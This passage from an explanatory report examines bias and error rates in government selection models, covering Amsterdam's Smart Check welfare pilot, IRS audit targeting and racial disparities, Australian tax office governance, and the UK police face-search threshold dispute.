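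Much more money is at stake in Universal Credit claims than in advances, which totalled £0.8 billion in 2024–25. The National Audit Office puts Universal Credit spending at £79.2 billion in 2025–26, with overpayments of 8.5 per cent. The department checked a random sample of Universal Credit claims that year. It could run the new model over those claims to count the cases it misses and compare its results across groups before the model selects anyone. During the live test, the department could mix randomly chosen claims into the reviewers' lists, as it already does with advances.

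Parliament has had trouble getting figures. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the results varied by protected characteristic. The minister replied that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The reply contained no figures for the advances model, which sends requests to an employee who decides whether to pay. MPs might do better to ask about every model that selects people for any kind of check.

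### France's untested score

French officials have unusually good data for a fairness test because they fit their score to randomly drawn files, which avoids the problem of selective labels. If analysts added each claimant's age, sex and disability status, they could compare the groups on every measure in the invented example.

Yet Cnaf confirmed to journalists that it had never audited an earlier version of its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Campaigners have asked France's highest administrative court to ban the model's score, which they claim discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities.

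The published weights partly support the claim about income, because receiving a substantial in-work benefit raises a household's score, and that benefit goes to people with modest earnings. The family benefit offices can reply that these households have more overpayments, perhaps because their entitlement changes whenever their pay does. If so, low-paid workers are like the self-employed people in the earlier example. A flag may be as reliable for them as for anyone else, but the model will flag a larger share of the honest claimants among them. The court has to decide whether the money recovered justifies that burden, and error rates for each group are the best evidence on that question.

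### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworkers who decide which new welfare applications go to investigators. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find problems in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, which excluded gender, nationality and age, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

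The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how far the choice of measure matters in practice:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
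| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

On measures other than precision, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse than Dutch ones. Precision alone would have suggested the reverse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one.

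To correct this, the data scientists retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which Western applicants had merited investigation or non-Western applicants had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the association in the training data between errors and the characteristics of non-Western applicants. When the city tested the retrained model on the same applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

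Other gaps grew, both in the share of wrong flags and between full-time parents and other applicants, a difference nobody had tried to reduce. Lighthouse Reports regards such trade-offs as unavoidable. They are unavoidable when the aim is to make every measure equal across groups with different error rates, but better inputs can sometimes improve several measures at once.

From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations while barely improving the chance of finding a problem. The city dropped the model in late November 2023.

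The training sample was fairly clearly one cause of the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in it had merited investigation, but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of applicants. A model trained on such a sample will overestimate risk, and a higher threshold could have corrected that. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since the training data was collected, the reweighting may have gone too far, or three months may have been too short to tell a real pattern from chance.

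The journalists had to trust the city's figures because, for privacy reasons, the city ran their tests itself and returned only totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the main findings agree with its internal reports, and a city trying to hide something would be unlikely to have given the journalists such unflattering figures.

### Were the caseworkers any fairer?

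Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the first model's pattern. Overall, though, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers in the test on old applications. In the live pilot it replaced them completely, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applicants. The city could have kept a comparison by sending a random sample of applications through the old process.

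More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser for the city, so the old process was not very accurate. Its bias might have stayed unknown without Smart Check, because nobody would have had a reason to measure it.

An agency can avoid biased selection by checking everyone. Amsterdam visited every applicant at home until 2007, and everyone who wanted a Universal Credit advance in the UK used to attend a face-to-face meeting. But this puts every honest applicant through a check and takes a great deal of staff time. Random selection spreads the burden evenly and takes less staff time, though it finds fewer errors per check. A biased model has to do better than random selection, and a model as weak as Rotterdam's does not clearly do so.

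### Proof of failure, or a test that worked?

Some of Smart Check's critics think the pilot confirmed that governments should not use such models on welfare applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, saw problems in Smart Check that no technical change could fix. In March 2022, before the first test results, a council of benefit recipients and advocates told the city to stop. The council wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Better error rates would not answer that objection, which is to treating every applicant as a possible suspect.

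Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the city had taken a scientific approach by trying the model to see whether it worked. On this view, the testing succeeded because it revealed the first model's bias before it affected anyone, and the live pilot revealed the second model's faults within months, whereas the Dutch childcare model ran for years.

Amsterdam's experience supports de Koning on testing and gives the critics a good argument about cost. The city worked carefully on the model for years and consulted widely, but the result was no more useful than its caseworkers. This does not prove that every such model will fail. The arithmetic that prevents equality on every measure also applies to caseworkers, so it is no reason to prefer their choices to a model's.

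Amsterdam could also stop more easily than most agencies could. Smart Check was a pilot, caseworkers still knew how to do the job without it, and the city had said what the model had to achieve. The British department found faults in a model it had used for several years and kept using it while retraining it. That may have been reasonable given the short delays, but the department had not said beforehand what disparity would be too large. An agency that tests an embedded model should set that limit before it sees the results and decide who will check claims if the model exceeds it.

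## Changing what a tax audit model selects for

A model can predict accurately and still select the wrong cases if it predicts the wrong thing. Suppose a tax agency can audit only one of two returns. Return A has a 60 per cent chance of containing a $1,000 error, and an audit by letter costs $50. Return B has a 20 per cent chance of containing a $20,000 error, but an audit costs $1,000 because an examiner has to go through the taxpayer's books.

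The model puts A first if it ranks returns by their chance of error, but B first if it ranks them by expected net recovery (the chance of an error times its size, minus the cost of the audit), which is $550 for A and $3,000 for B.

Changing the threshold can't turn the first ranking into the second. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the agency audits A but not B, and at 10 per cent it audits both, along with every return ranked between them. To select B ahead of A, the agency has to change the target, the quantity the model predicts. Removing an input, as the Dutch tax administration did with nationality, doesn't change the target.

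### How the IRS selects returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses several models to select tax returns for audit. The oldest, the Discriminant Index Function, dates from 1969. Analysts fit it to audits of randomly chosen returns, and it scores new returns by how promising an audit would be. Managers told the agency's inspector general, TIGTA, that the function is not AI, although it learns from past examples. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) reports that the function selected about 29 per cent of the field audits that the small business division closed in fiscal year 2023.

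A different system, the Dependent Database, selects most audits of people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. It combines fixed rules with risk scores and uses records of births and child custody to find people who claimed credits they did not qualify for. In 2014 it selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited, with no human review at the selection step.

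Some newer models don't learn from past audits. One estimates what each line of a return should contain, given the other lines, and compares this with what the taxpayer reported. It then suggests the three most suspicious issues to the examiner. This method can't copy the habits of past auditors, but it flags returns for being unusual, and an unusual return may be honest. Someone who gives a third of her income to charity could look much like someone who invented the donations.

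The IRS has also piloted a model that uses the same data to choose which returns to audit. The audits it chose found more additional tax per hour of examiners' time, but more of them ended with no change to the tax. Return B has the same trade-off, since an audit of B has an 80 per cent chance of finding nothing, compared with 40 per cent for A. As of May 2025, the IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

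### The master file underneath

The IRS keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system more than 60 years old, written in assembly language and COBOL. In 2009, the IRS abandoned its first attempt to replace it, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. A second project has since copied the data to modern storage.

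The agency is translating the old code into Java, one batch program at a time. The IRS's *Capital Investment Plan* for fiscal year 2027 reports that several programs that prepare transactions before they reach taxpayers' accounts are in production. Two more critical programs have run on a new processing engine since mid-2025. The agency has not begun work on the store that holds the accounts or on the programs that finalise them. New staff rarely know the old languages, and the employees who do are already eligible to retire.

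The master file slows many changes, but it doesn't seem to be what keeps the IRS from choosing a new target. The agency developed and piloted its new selection models while the old code was still running.

### Audit rates by race

The best evidence on how a model's target affects audit selection comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included an IRS employee and a Treasury employee, studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed.

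The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. About 12 per cent of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, her surname twice as common and her neighbourhood four times as common, the odds rise 24-fold, to a probability of 77 per cent. This calculation assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which is not quite true. The researchers therefore checked the results against the race that about 2.5 million matched taxpayers had reported in North Carolina voter records.

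They then estimated the gap in two ways. The first counts the taxpayer in the example as 77 per cent of a Black taxpayer and 23 per cent of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, so it underestimates the gap. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 100 per cent. It overestimates the gap because, even among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher probability of being Black more often, perhaps because they tend to be poorer. The North Carolina data supported both explanations, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

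Elzayn and colleagues concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others. They found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. This difference accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the overall gap in the researchers' main calculation, and for 32 to 83 per cent in alternative ones.

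The selection software did not use race. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so larger errors did not explain the gap.

### What happened when the researchers changed the target

The researchers simulated other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. To avoid selective labels, they used random audits from 2010 to 2014. They ranked the audited returns by different targets and selected the top 1.45 per cent, which was the real audit rate for claimants. Two rankings used a machine learning model's predictions. The other two used the errors that the random audits had found, to show what perfect prediction would achieve.

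| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect prediction | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Total underreported tax, perfect prediction | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

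A model that predicted overclaimed credits produced almost the same gap as the real system. One that predicted all underreported tax reversed the gap, selecting other claimants for audit at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. This second model selected Black claimants less often at every audit rate the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 3 per cent.

The reason is that the largest errors come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the EITC. Suppose someone conceals enough income to avoid $12,000 in tax and also receives a $3,000 credit. A model built to find only overclaimed credits counts $3,000 of the $15,000 total. The people with the largest hidden business incomes are disproportionately not Black.

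Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim. The researchers think family structure is one likely cause. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child often can't claim that child.

A new target would not fix everything. If the IRS could predict overclaimed credits perfectly, the gap among claimants would be 1.08 percentage points, but the actual gap was 1.96 points. Some of the difference probably comes from prediction errors that fall unevenly by race. For example, the birth records the IRS uses are more likely to lack the father's identity when a Black taxpayer claims the child, which makes it harder to confirm that a man is claiming his own child. The Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), which advises the Treasury, reported that the IRS had made significant progress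 in filling in such missing information and was testing data from healthcare tax forms.

The simulations count the extra tax that auditors recommend, not the amount the IRS finally collects, and they leave out some practical constraints, such as which errors an auditor can resolve by letter.

### Why cheap audits can still win

Expected net recovery is the right ranking when an agency can audit a fixed number of returns and pay for whichever it picks. When money is the limit, recovery per dollar spent is a better guide. If the agency in the first example has many returns like A and only $1,000 to spend, it can audit 20 of them for an expected $11,000 after costs, or one return like B for an expected $3,000. The expected recovery per dollar spent is $12 for A and $4 for B.

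The EITC figures show the same conflict. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 on average, against $23.09 for other claimants. Selecting returns by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted overclaimed credits would raise the share of audits involving such income from 3 to 93 per cent, and the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345. Each audit would also find about $4,200 more underreported tax, which easily justifies the extra $312 if Congress provides the money.

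On a fixed budget, however, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many audits. At the average amounts in the table, 1,000 audits aimed at credits would find about $6 million, while the 97 business audits possible for the same money would find about $1 million. This comparison understates what the new target would find, because a smaller programme could audit only the most promising returns. But it helps explain why an agency short of money might keep the old target. Elzayn and colleagues also expect the IRS would have to audit fewer EITC claimants in the short term.

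Staff skills are another constraint, since an employee who checks birth certificates by mail can't immediately audit a construction firm. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 15 per cent of its mail examiners and 25 to 40 per cent of the examiners who audit in person. The average EITC audit takes only five hours to close, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*.

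Mail audits can also look more successful than they are. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS generally disallows the credit, so auditing a parent who did not understand the letter can count as a correct selection. The IRS conducts about two-thirds of EITC audits before it pays the refund, so it doesn't have to collect the money later.

Some benefits of expensive audits appear only in later years. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally improve people's later tax reporting, whereas mail audits sometimes make it worse. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. A manager who has to meet this year's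 targets with this year's staff may still prefer return A.

The IRS also has policy reasons to check credits. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, and the estimated rate for the EITC rose from 24 per cent in 2020 to 32 per cent in 2022. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underreporting.

### What the IRS did about the gap

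The researchers released their first version in January 2023. That May the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was "deeply concerned by these findings". Werfel promised to examine how much its audit priorities, automated processes and data contributed to the gap, according to WRVO (2023), a public radio station. In September Werfel announced that the IRS would substantially cut mail audits of the EITC and several other credits for fiscal year 2024, as Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants* reported.

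A cut of this kind has the same effect as raising the threshold. If the IRS halved EITC audits evenly, the audit rate would fall from 3.00 to 1.50 per cent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to 0.52 per cent for others. The gap in percentage points would halve and many people would avoid an audit, but Black claimants would still be audited at 2.9 times the rate of others. The IRS has to select a different mix of claimants to change that ratio.

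The IRS has taken some steps towards this. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) confirms the cut but concludes that the agency still needed to define how it would reduce racial disparity. TIGTA found that the IRS had developed and tested two new models for selecting EITC cases but had no results yet. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection annually and keep a log of changes. If the new models still predict overclaimed credits, the simulations suggest that much of the gap will remain.

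GAO, the congressional auditor, found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the rules and filters in the Dependent Database, according to FedScoop's *IRS’s AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. In January 2025, GAO still listed its recommendations on the subject as open, and the IRS planned to take another year to finish guidance on using research about audit equity.

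The agency then lost many of the people who could do this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS's research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. According to GAO, the IRS had seven commissioners between January and August 2025, and its earlier workforce plans are on hold. TIGTA expected budget cuts to prevent a planned increase in audits of large companies and partnerships. The researchers' estimates end with returns for 2018, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed since the IRS changed course.

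### Missing records in the United States and Australia

An agency can't tell whether a new target works unless it tracks the results. In March 2021, the IRS began using a model that looks for anomalies in the returns of companies with $10 million to $250 million in assets. More than three years later, the division responsible had no specific data on the results of the resulting audits. The IRS had tested its models before using them, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS lacked sufficient processes to show whether they performed better than the methods they replaced.

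TIGTA recommended using audit results to refine the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. That should help, but the IRS still needs random audits to find the kinds of error its models miss.

The IRS has also piloted AI to choose the sample for those random audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) found that the agency had not finished documenting which modelling options it had considered, how it set risk levels or how it divided the data. Good records are especially important because the IRS uses these audits to fit the 1969 score and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. If the sample overrepresents high-risk returns, analysts also need to know by how much so that they can correct for it. By August 2025 the IRS had fully carried out three of GAO's recommendations on documentation, but in May it had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing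 priorities.

In June 2025, the IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses, and over a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. Without that explanation, a reviewer has little basis for judging whether a model has the right target.

The Australian Taxation Office had similar problems. In a February 2025 report on the tax office's governance of AI, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) counted 43 models that the tax office had built itself and was using in May 2024. By August 2024, 74 per cent of its models, or about 32, lacked the completed data ethics assessments that its own framework required. The auditors also found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of the 14 models it had put into service since July 2023.

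The tax office had mostly defined the problem each of the 14 models was meant to solve, so each model's purpose was usually on record. It had assessed ethical, privacy and legal questions less thoroughly. For its models of work-related expenses, it had examined two possible biases, but its regular reporting did not include a baseline for measuring what difference the models made. A missing assessment doesn't prove that a model treats anyone badly. The auditors examined how the office managed its models and did not measure whom the models selected.

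The office agreed to all seven recommendations. It planned to finish an AI policy and guidance on risk by December 2025, and an office-wide system for monitoring its models by December 2026. ANAO's *Australian Taxation Office*, a later overview, still lists IT and data governance among the office's main risks. ANAO's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* describes a possible further audit.

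### The case for keeping selection rules secret

Tax agencies have a stronger case for secrecy than most benefits agencies. The IRS let the researchers see how it selects audits but restricted what they could publish, because it worried that people would game the models. Tips for avoiding an audit could spread especially quickly among taxpayers, since over 95 per cent use a professional preparer or guided software.

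This argument is convincing for thresholds and the details that raise a score, but much less so for the target. The US government has already disclosed that it uses the Dependent Database, which includes birth and custody records, to look for people who don't qualify for credits. It has also said that it doesn't consider race or where a taxpayer lives when selecting audits. A parent couldn't learn from these disclosures how to get a false claim past the system.

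The published version of TIGTA's report on the selection models has many blacked-out passages, including some that seem to describe test results. The IRS also withheld 65 of its 126 AI uses from public reporting, either as sensitive or as exempt research. Some of these uses may need protection, but a tax cheat would learn little from the overall share of audits that find nothing. The IRS could keep what triggers an audit secret and still publish each model's target, its audit rates by group and how often its audits change the tax.

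## Replacing a face-matching algorithm in a live police database

Replacing a face-matching algorithm takes more work than giving a tax agency's model a new target, which leaves the taxpayer records unchanged. The old face-matching algorithm has turned every stored photograph into a template that no other algorithm can use. The UK's Police National Database has this problem. Its face search wrongly returns people from some ethnic groups much more often than others. The government has bought a replacement, which engineers have to install while police forces keep running thousands of searches a week.

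### From a camera still to a list of faces

An inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002 recommended a national system for sharing police intelligence, and the database went live in 2011. Face search followed in 2013 and was upgraded in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain, but POST, Parliament's science and technology office, puts the number of facial records at over 16.5 million. London's Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches in 2023–24 and Police Scotland 3,813, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review*.

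Suppose a shop camera records a burglar. An officer uploads a still from the video, known as the probe image, and the software scores how similar the probe image's template is to that of each stored photograph. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, notes that suppliers treat their methods for making and comparing templates as intellectual property.

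The police can set the maximum number of faces a search returns and the threshold a score must pass. Without a threshold, the search always returns somebody. If an officer searches for a burglar who has never been arrested, the officer still gets a ranked list of the people who look most like the burglar.

Testers measure two kinds of search separately. In a mated search, the database contains another photograph of the person in the probe image. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return that photograph. In a non-mated search, the database has no photograph of the person, so every face returned is wrong. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one face above the threshold, so a search that returns five wrong faces counts only once.

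### What the laboratory measured

The current software is version 5.5 of a product by the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested it and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. They mixed the volunteers' custody-style pictures with about 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women.

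The testers then ran 3,513 mated searches, using other pictures of the volunteers, such as selfies and smartphone photographs. For the 3,914 non-mated searches, they left the volunteer's own picture out of the database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the mated searches.

The results with a threshold are easier to compare as counts per 1,000 searches. The second column shows how many mated searches found the right person, and the others show how many non-mated searches returned a wrong person.

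| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong face returned, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned a wrong face about 10 per cent of the time. The figure was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 5.3 per cent for Asian men. Searches for people under 42 also produced more false matches than searches for older people.

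The ratios between groups are much less certain than the existence of a gap. The figure of 0.04 per cent for white volunteers seems to come from a single person, since its margin of error is as large as the figure. The ratio between Black and white volunteers is over 100 at this threshold, but another false match or two among white volunteers could have halved it. The ratio was about 10 at a threshold of 0.75, where there were more errors to count, and about 4 at 0.7, so a newspaper could accurately report any of these ratios, depending on the threshold it used.

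Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches but created a racial gap in correct matches. The software then found 979 of every 1,000 Asian people in the database, compared with 913 of every 1,000 white people and 869 of every 1,000 Black people. A missed match does not harm a suspect, but police also use face search to identify missing and dead people, whose families would want the match.

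### Who bears a false match

A false match usually harms the person it wrongly identifies, rather than the person in the probe image. Suppose police search for a Black woman who has never been arrested, and the system returns another Black woman whom police arrested once, years ago. The second woman may become a suspect in a crime she had nothing to do with, while the first remains unidentified.

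Most false matches are of the same ethnic group and sex as the person police are looking for, so who is falsely matched also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated how false matches would be distributed if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women account for about 1 per cent of those arrests but would be 9 per cent of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.7. Asian men account for 7 per cent of arrests and would be 27 per cent of these false matches. White men account for 69 per cent of arrests and would be 29 per cent.

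These estimates may not apply exactly to the real database, because the test database had the same number of photographs for each group. If the real database has fewer photographs of Black women, a search for a Black woman will compare her with fewer similar faces that could be mistaken for hers.

### The threshold that lasted a month

The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023. It received the first findings in March 2024, according to a written answer from the policing minister (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Wilding and Boffey found from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias that September (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias.

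The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but described "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

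Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell the journalists what threshold police were using, but the published results narrow it down. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds over 99 per cent of people who are in the database. In the laboratory, Cognitec's software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. It is hard to see why the threshold should be secret, since criminals could not exploit it.

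Responsibility for the search was split between the Home Office and the police. The Home Office bought the algorithm but issues no guidance on thresholds. Jones (2026) explained in *Police*, a second written answer, that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published an updated version that December.

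Nobody told the data protection regulator about the findings until about a week before publication, some 20 months after the Home Office received the first of them. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's "regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". Meanwhile, in 2025, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

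Local police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who hold forces to account, complained that people knew about the failures but did not tell the affected communities. "Policing cannot be left to mark its own homework," they said in Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias*.

The Home Office had some warning of the bias. Its tests in 2022, a year after the upgrade, found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied by race. The tests also found seven times as many correct matches as before the upgrade, which may explain why nobody treated the differences as urgent.

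### Why the drop was so much larger than in the laboratory

In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 eliminated 8 per cent of the correct matches. In police use, three-quarters of the searches that had returned a possible match no longer did so. The results differ partly because the laboratory figure covers only correct identifications, while the police figure covers every search that returned a possible match, whether or not the match was right.

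The fall from 56 to 14 per cent could therefore mean two very different things. Both cases below are invented, and each starts with 1,000 searches.

| | Case A, before | Case A, after | Case B, before | Case B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person returned | 150 | 135 | 500 | 138 |
| Only wrong faces returned | 410 | 5 | 60 | 2 |
| Any possible match | 560 | 140 | 560 | 140 |

In case A, the police lose 15 real leads with the higher threshold but avoid 405 useless ones, so reversing the increase was a mistake. In case B, they lose 362 real leads, so their complaints were justified.

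The size of the database is a reason to suspect something like case A. It holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test set, and each one is another chance to find a lookalike. If 1 per cent of non-mated searches returned a wrong face in the test, and every stored photograph were equally likely to cause an error, about 65 per cent of such searches would return a wrong face from a database of 19 million photographs. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches cluster on certain faces.

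Poor images are evidence for case B, though they don't fully settle the question either. The volunteers' pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a police probe may come from a doorbell camera on a dark evening. A blurred picture of the right person tends to get a lower score, so a higher threshold removes more correct matches. But Grother warns that very small images can also produce high scores for the wrong person, and that both kinds of error rise as a face turns away from the camera.

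Scottish figures don't settle it either. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of custody images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face matching. The 2 per cent in its title is far below 56 per cent and may count only matches that officers confirmed. If so, most of the possible matches in Scotland were never confirmed, as in case A. But the searches may also have failed because the stored images were poor.

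Police could compare the two thresholds by rerunning old searches. They would take a few hundred probe images from cases in which fingerprints or DNA later identified the person, and search for each one at both thresholds to measure the true positive rate on real images. They would then hide that person's photographs and repeat the search to measure the false positive rate against the full database. They would have to check for duplicate records first, because a person stored under two names can look like a false match.

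The sample should leave out cases that police solved through face search. The algorithm had already given the right person a high score in those cases, so including them would make it look better than it is, which is another example of the selective labels problem. Analysts should also record the quality of each image, since the best threshold for sharp photographs may be too high for CCTV images.

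Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. His criticism is fair if the police were in case A. In case B, more than convenience was at stake, because some of the lost leads would have identified violent offenders. The passages the journalists quote from the council's documents don't estimate how many of the lost matches were correct, and without an estimate the council had little basis for either decision.

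### Upgrade the old software or buy another?

A newer version of the same product might have reduced the bias sooner. Version 5.5 dates from 2020, and Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time the Home Office published the test, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company says its upgrades significantly reduced bias, and US tests partly support this. The false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9 per cent with a 2018 version to 0.5 per cent with one from 2024.

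An upgrade keeps the supplier and much of the surrounding software, but the buyer would still have to do most of the testing that a new supplier would require. Cognitec completely replaced its face-finding component between the two versions, and a new matching algorithm usually needs new templates even if the same company made it. A competition would at least let the buyer compare several algorithms before committing to one.

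Leaving the software alone is the worst choice. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it. They stopped using it in 2025. Grother lists legacy algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that allow regular updates. A contract could, for example, require the supplier to offer a tested new version every two years and help with the transition.

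### Moving millions of photographs to a new algorithm

The agency has to make the new templates from the original photographs, because it can't reliably convert the old ones. An agency that had kept only templates to save space would have to photograph everyone again. Keeping the originals reduces people's privacy, so before making the new templates, the agency should delete any photographs it no longer has a legal right to hold.

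Next, the new software has to make a template from each remaining photograph. At 10 photographs a second, 19 million would take about 22 days, and several computers could share the work. New custody images keep arriving, so both algorithms have to process them until the changeover is complete.

Some photographs will not produce a usable reference. The Cognitec software produced 179,916 usable references from a set of test images, and its intended replacement produced 180,183 from the same set. If the difference of 267 scaled to the whole database, about 28,000 photographs would be searchable with one algorithm but not the other. Officers would not notice a failed photograph, because the person would never appear in the results. The agency should keep a list of the failures and check whether they are more common in some groups.

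The old threshold can't be reused with the new algorithm, because different algorithms score matches on different scales. Grother gives the scores that four algorithms assigned to two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave it 0.562, a failed match. Idemia's 2024 algorithm gave it 6,803.72. Anyone who kept a threshold of 0.5 when switching from the NEC algorithm to the Paravision one would reject this strong match.

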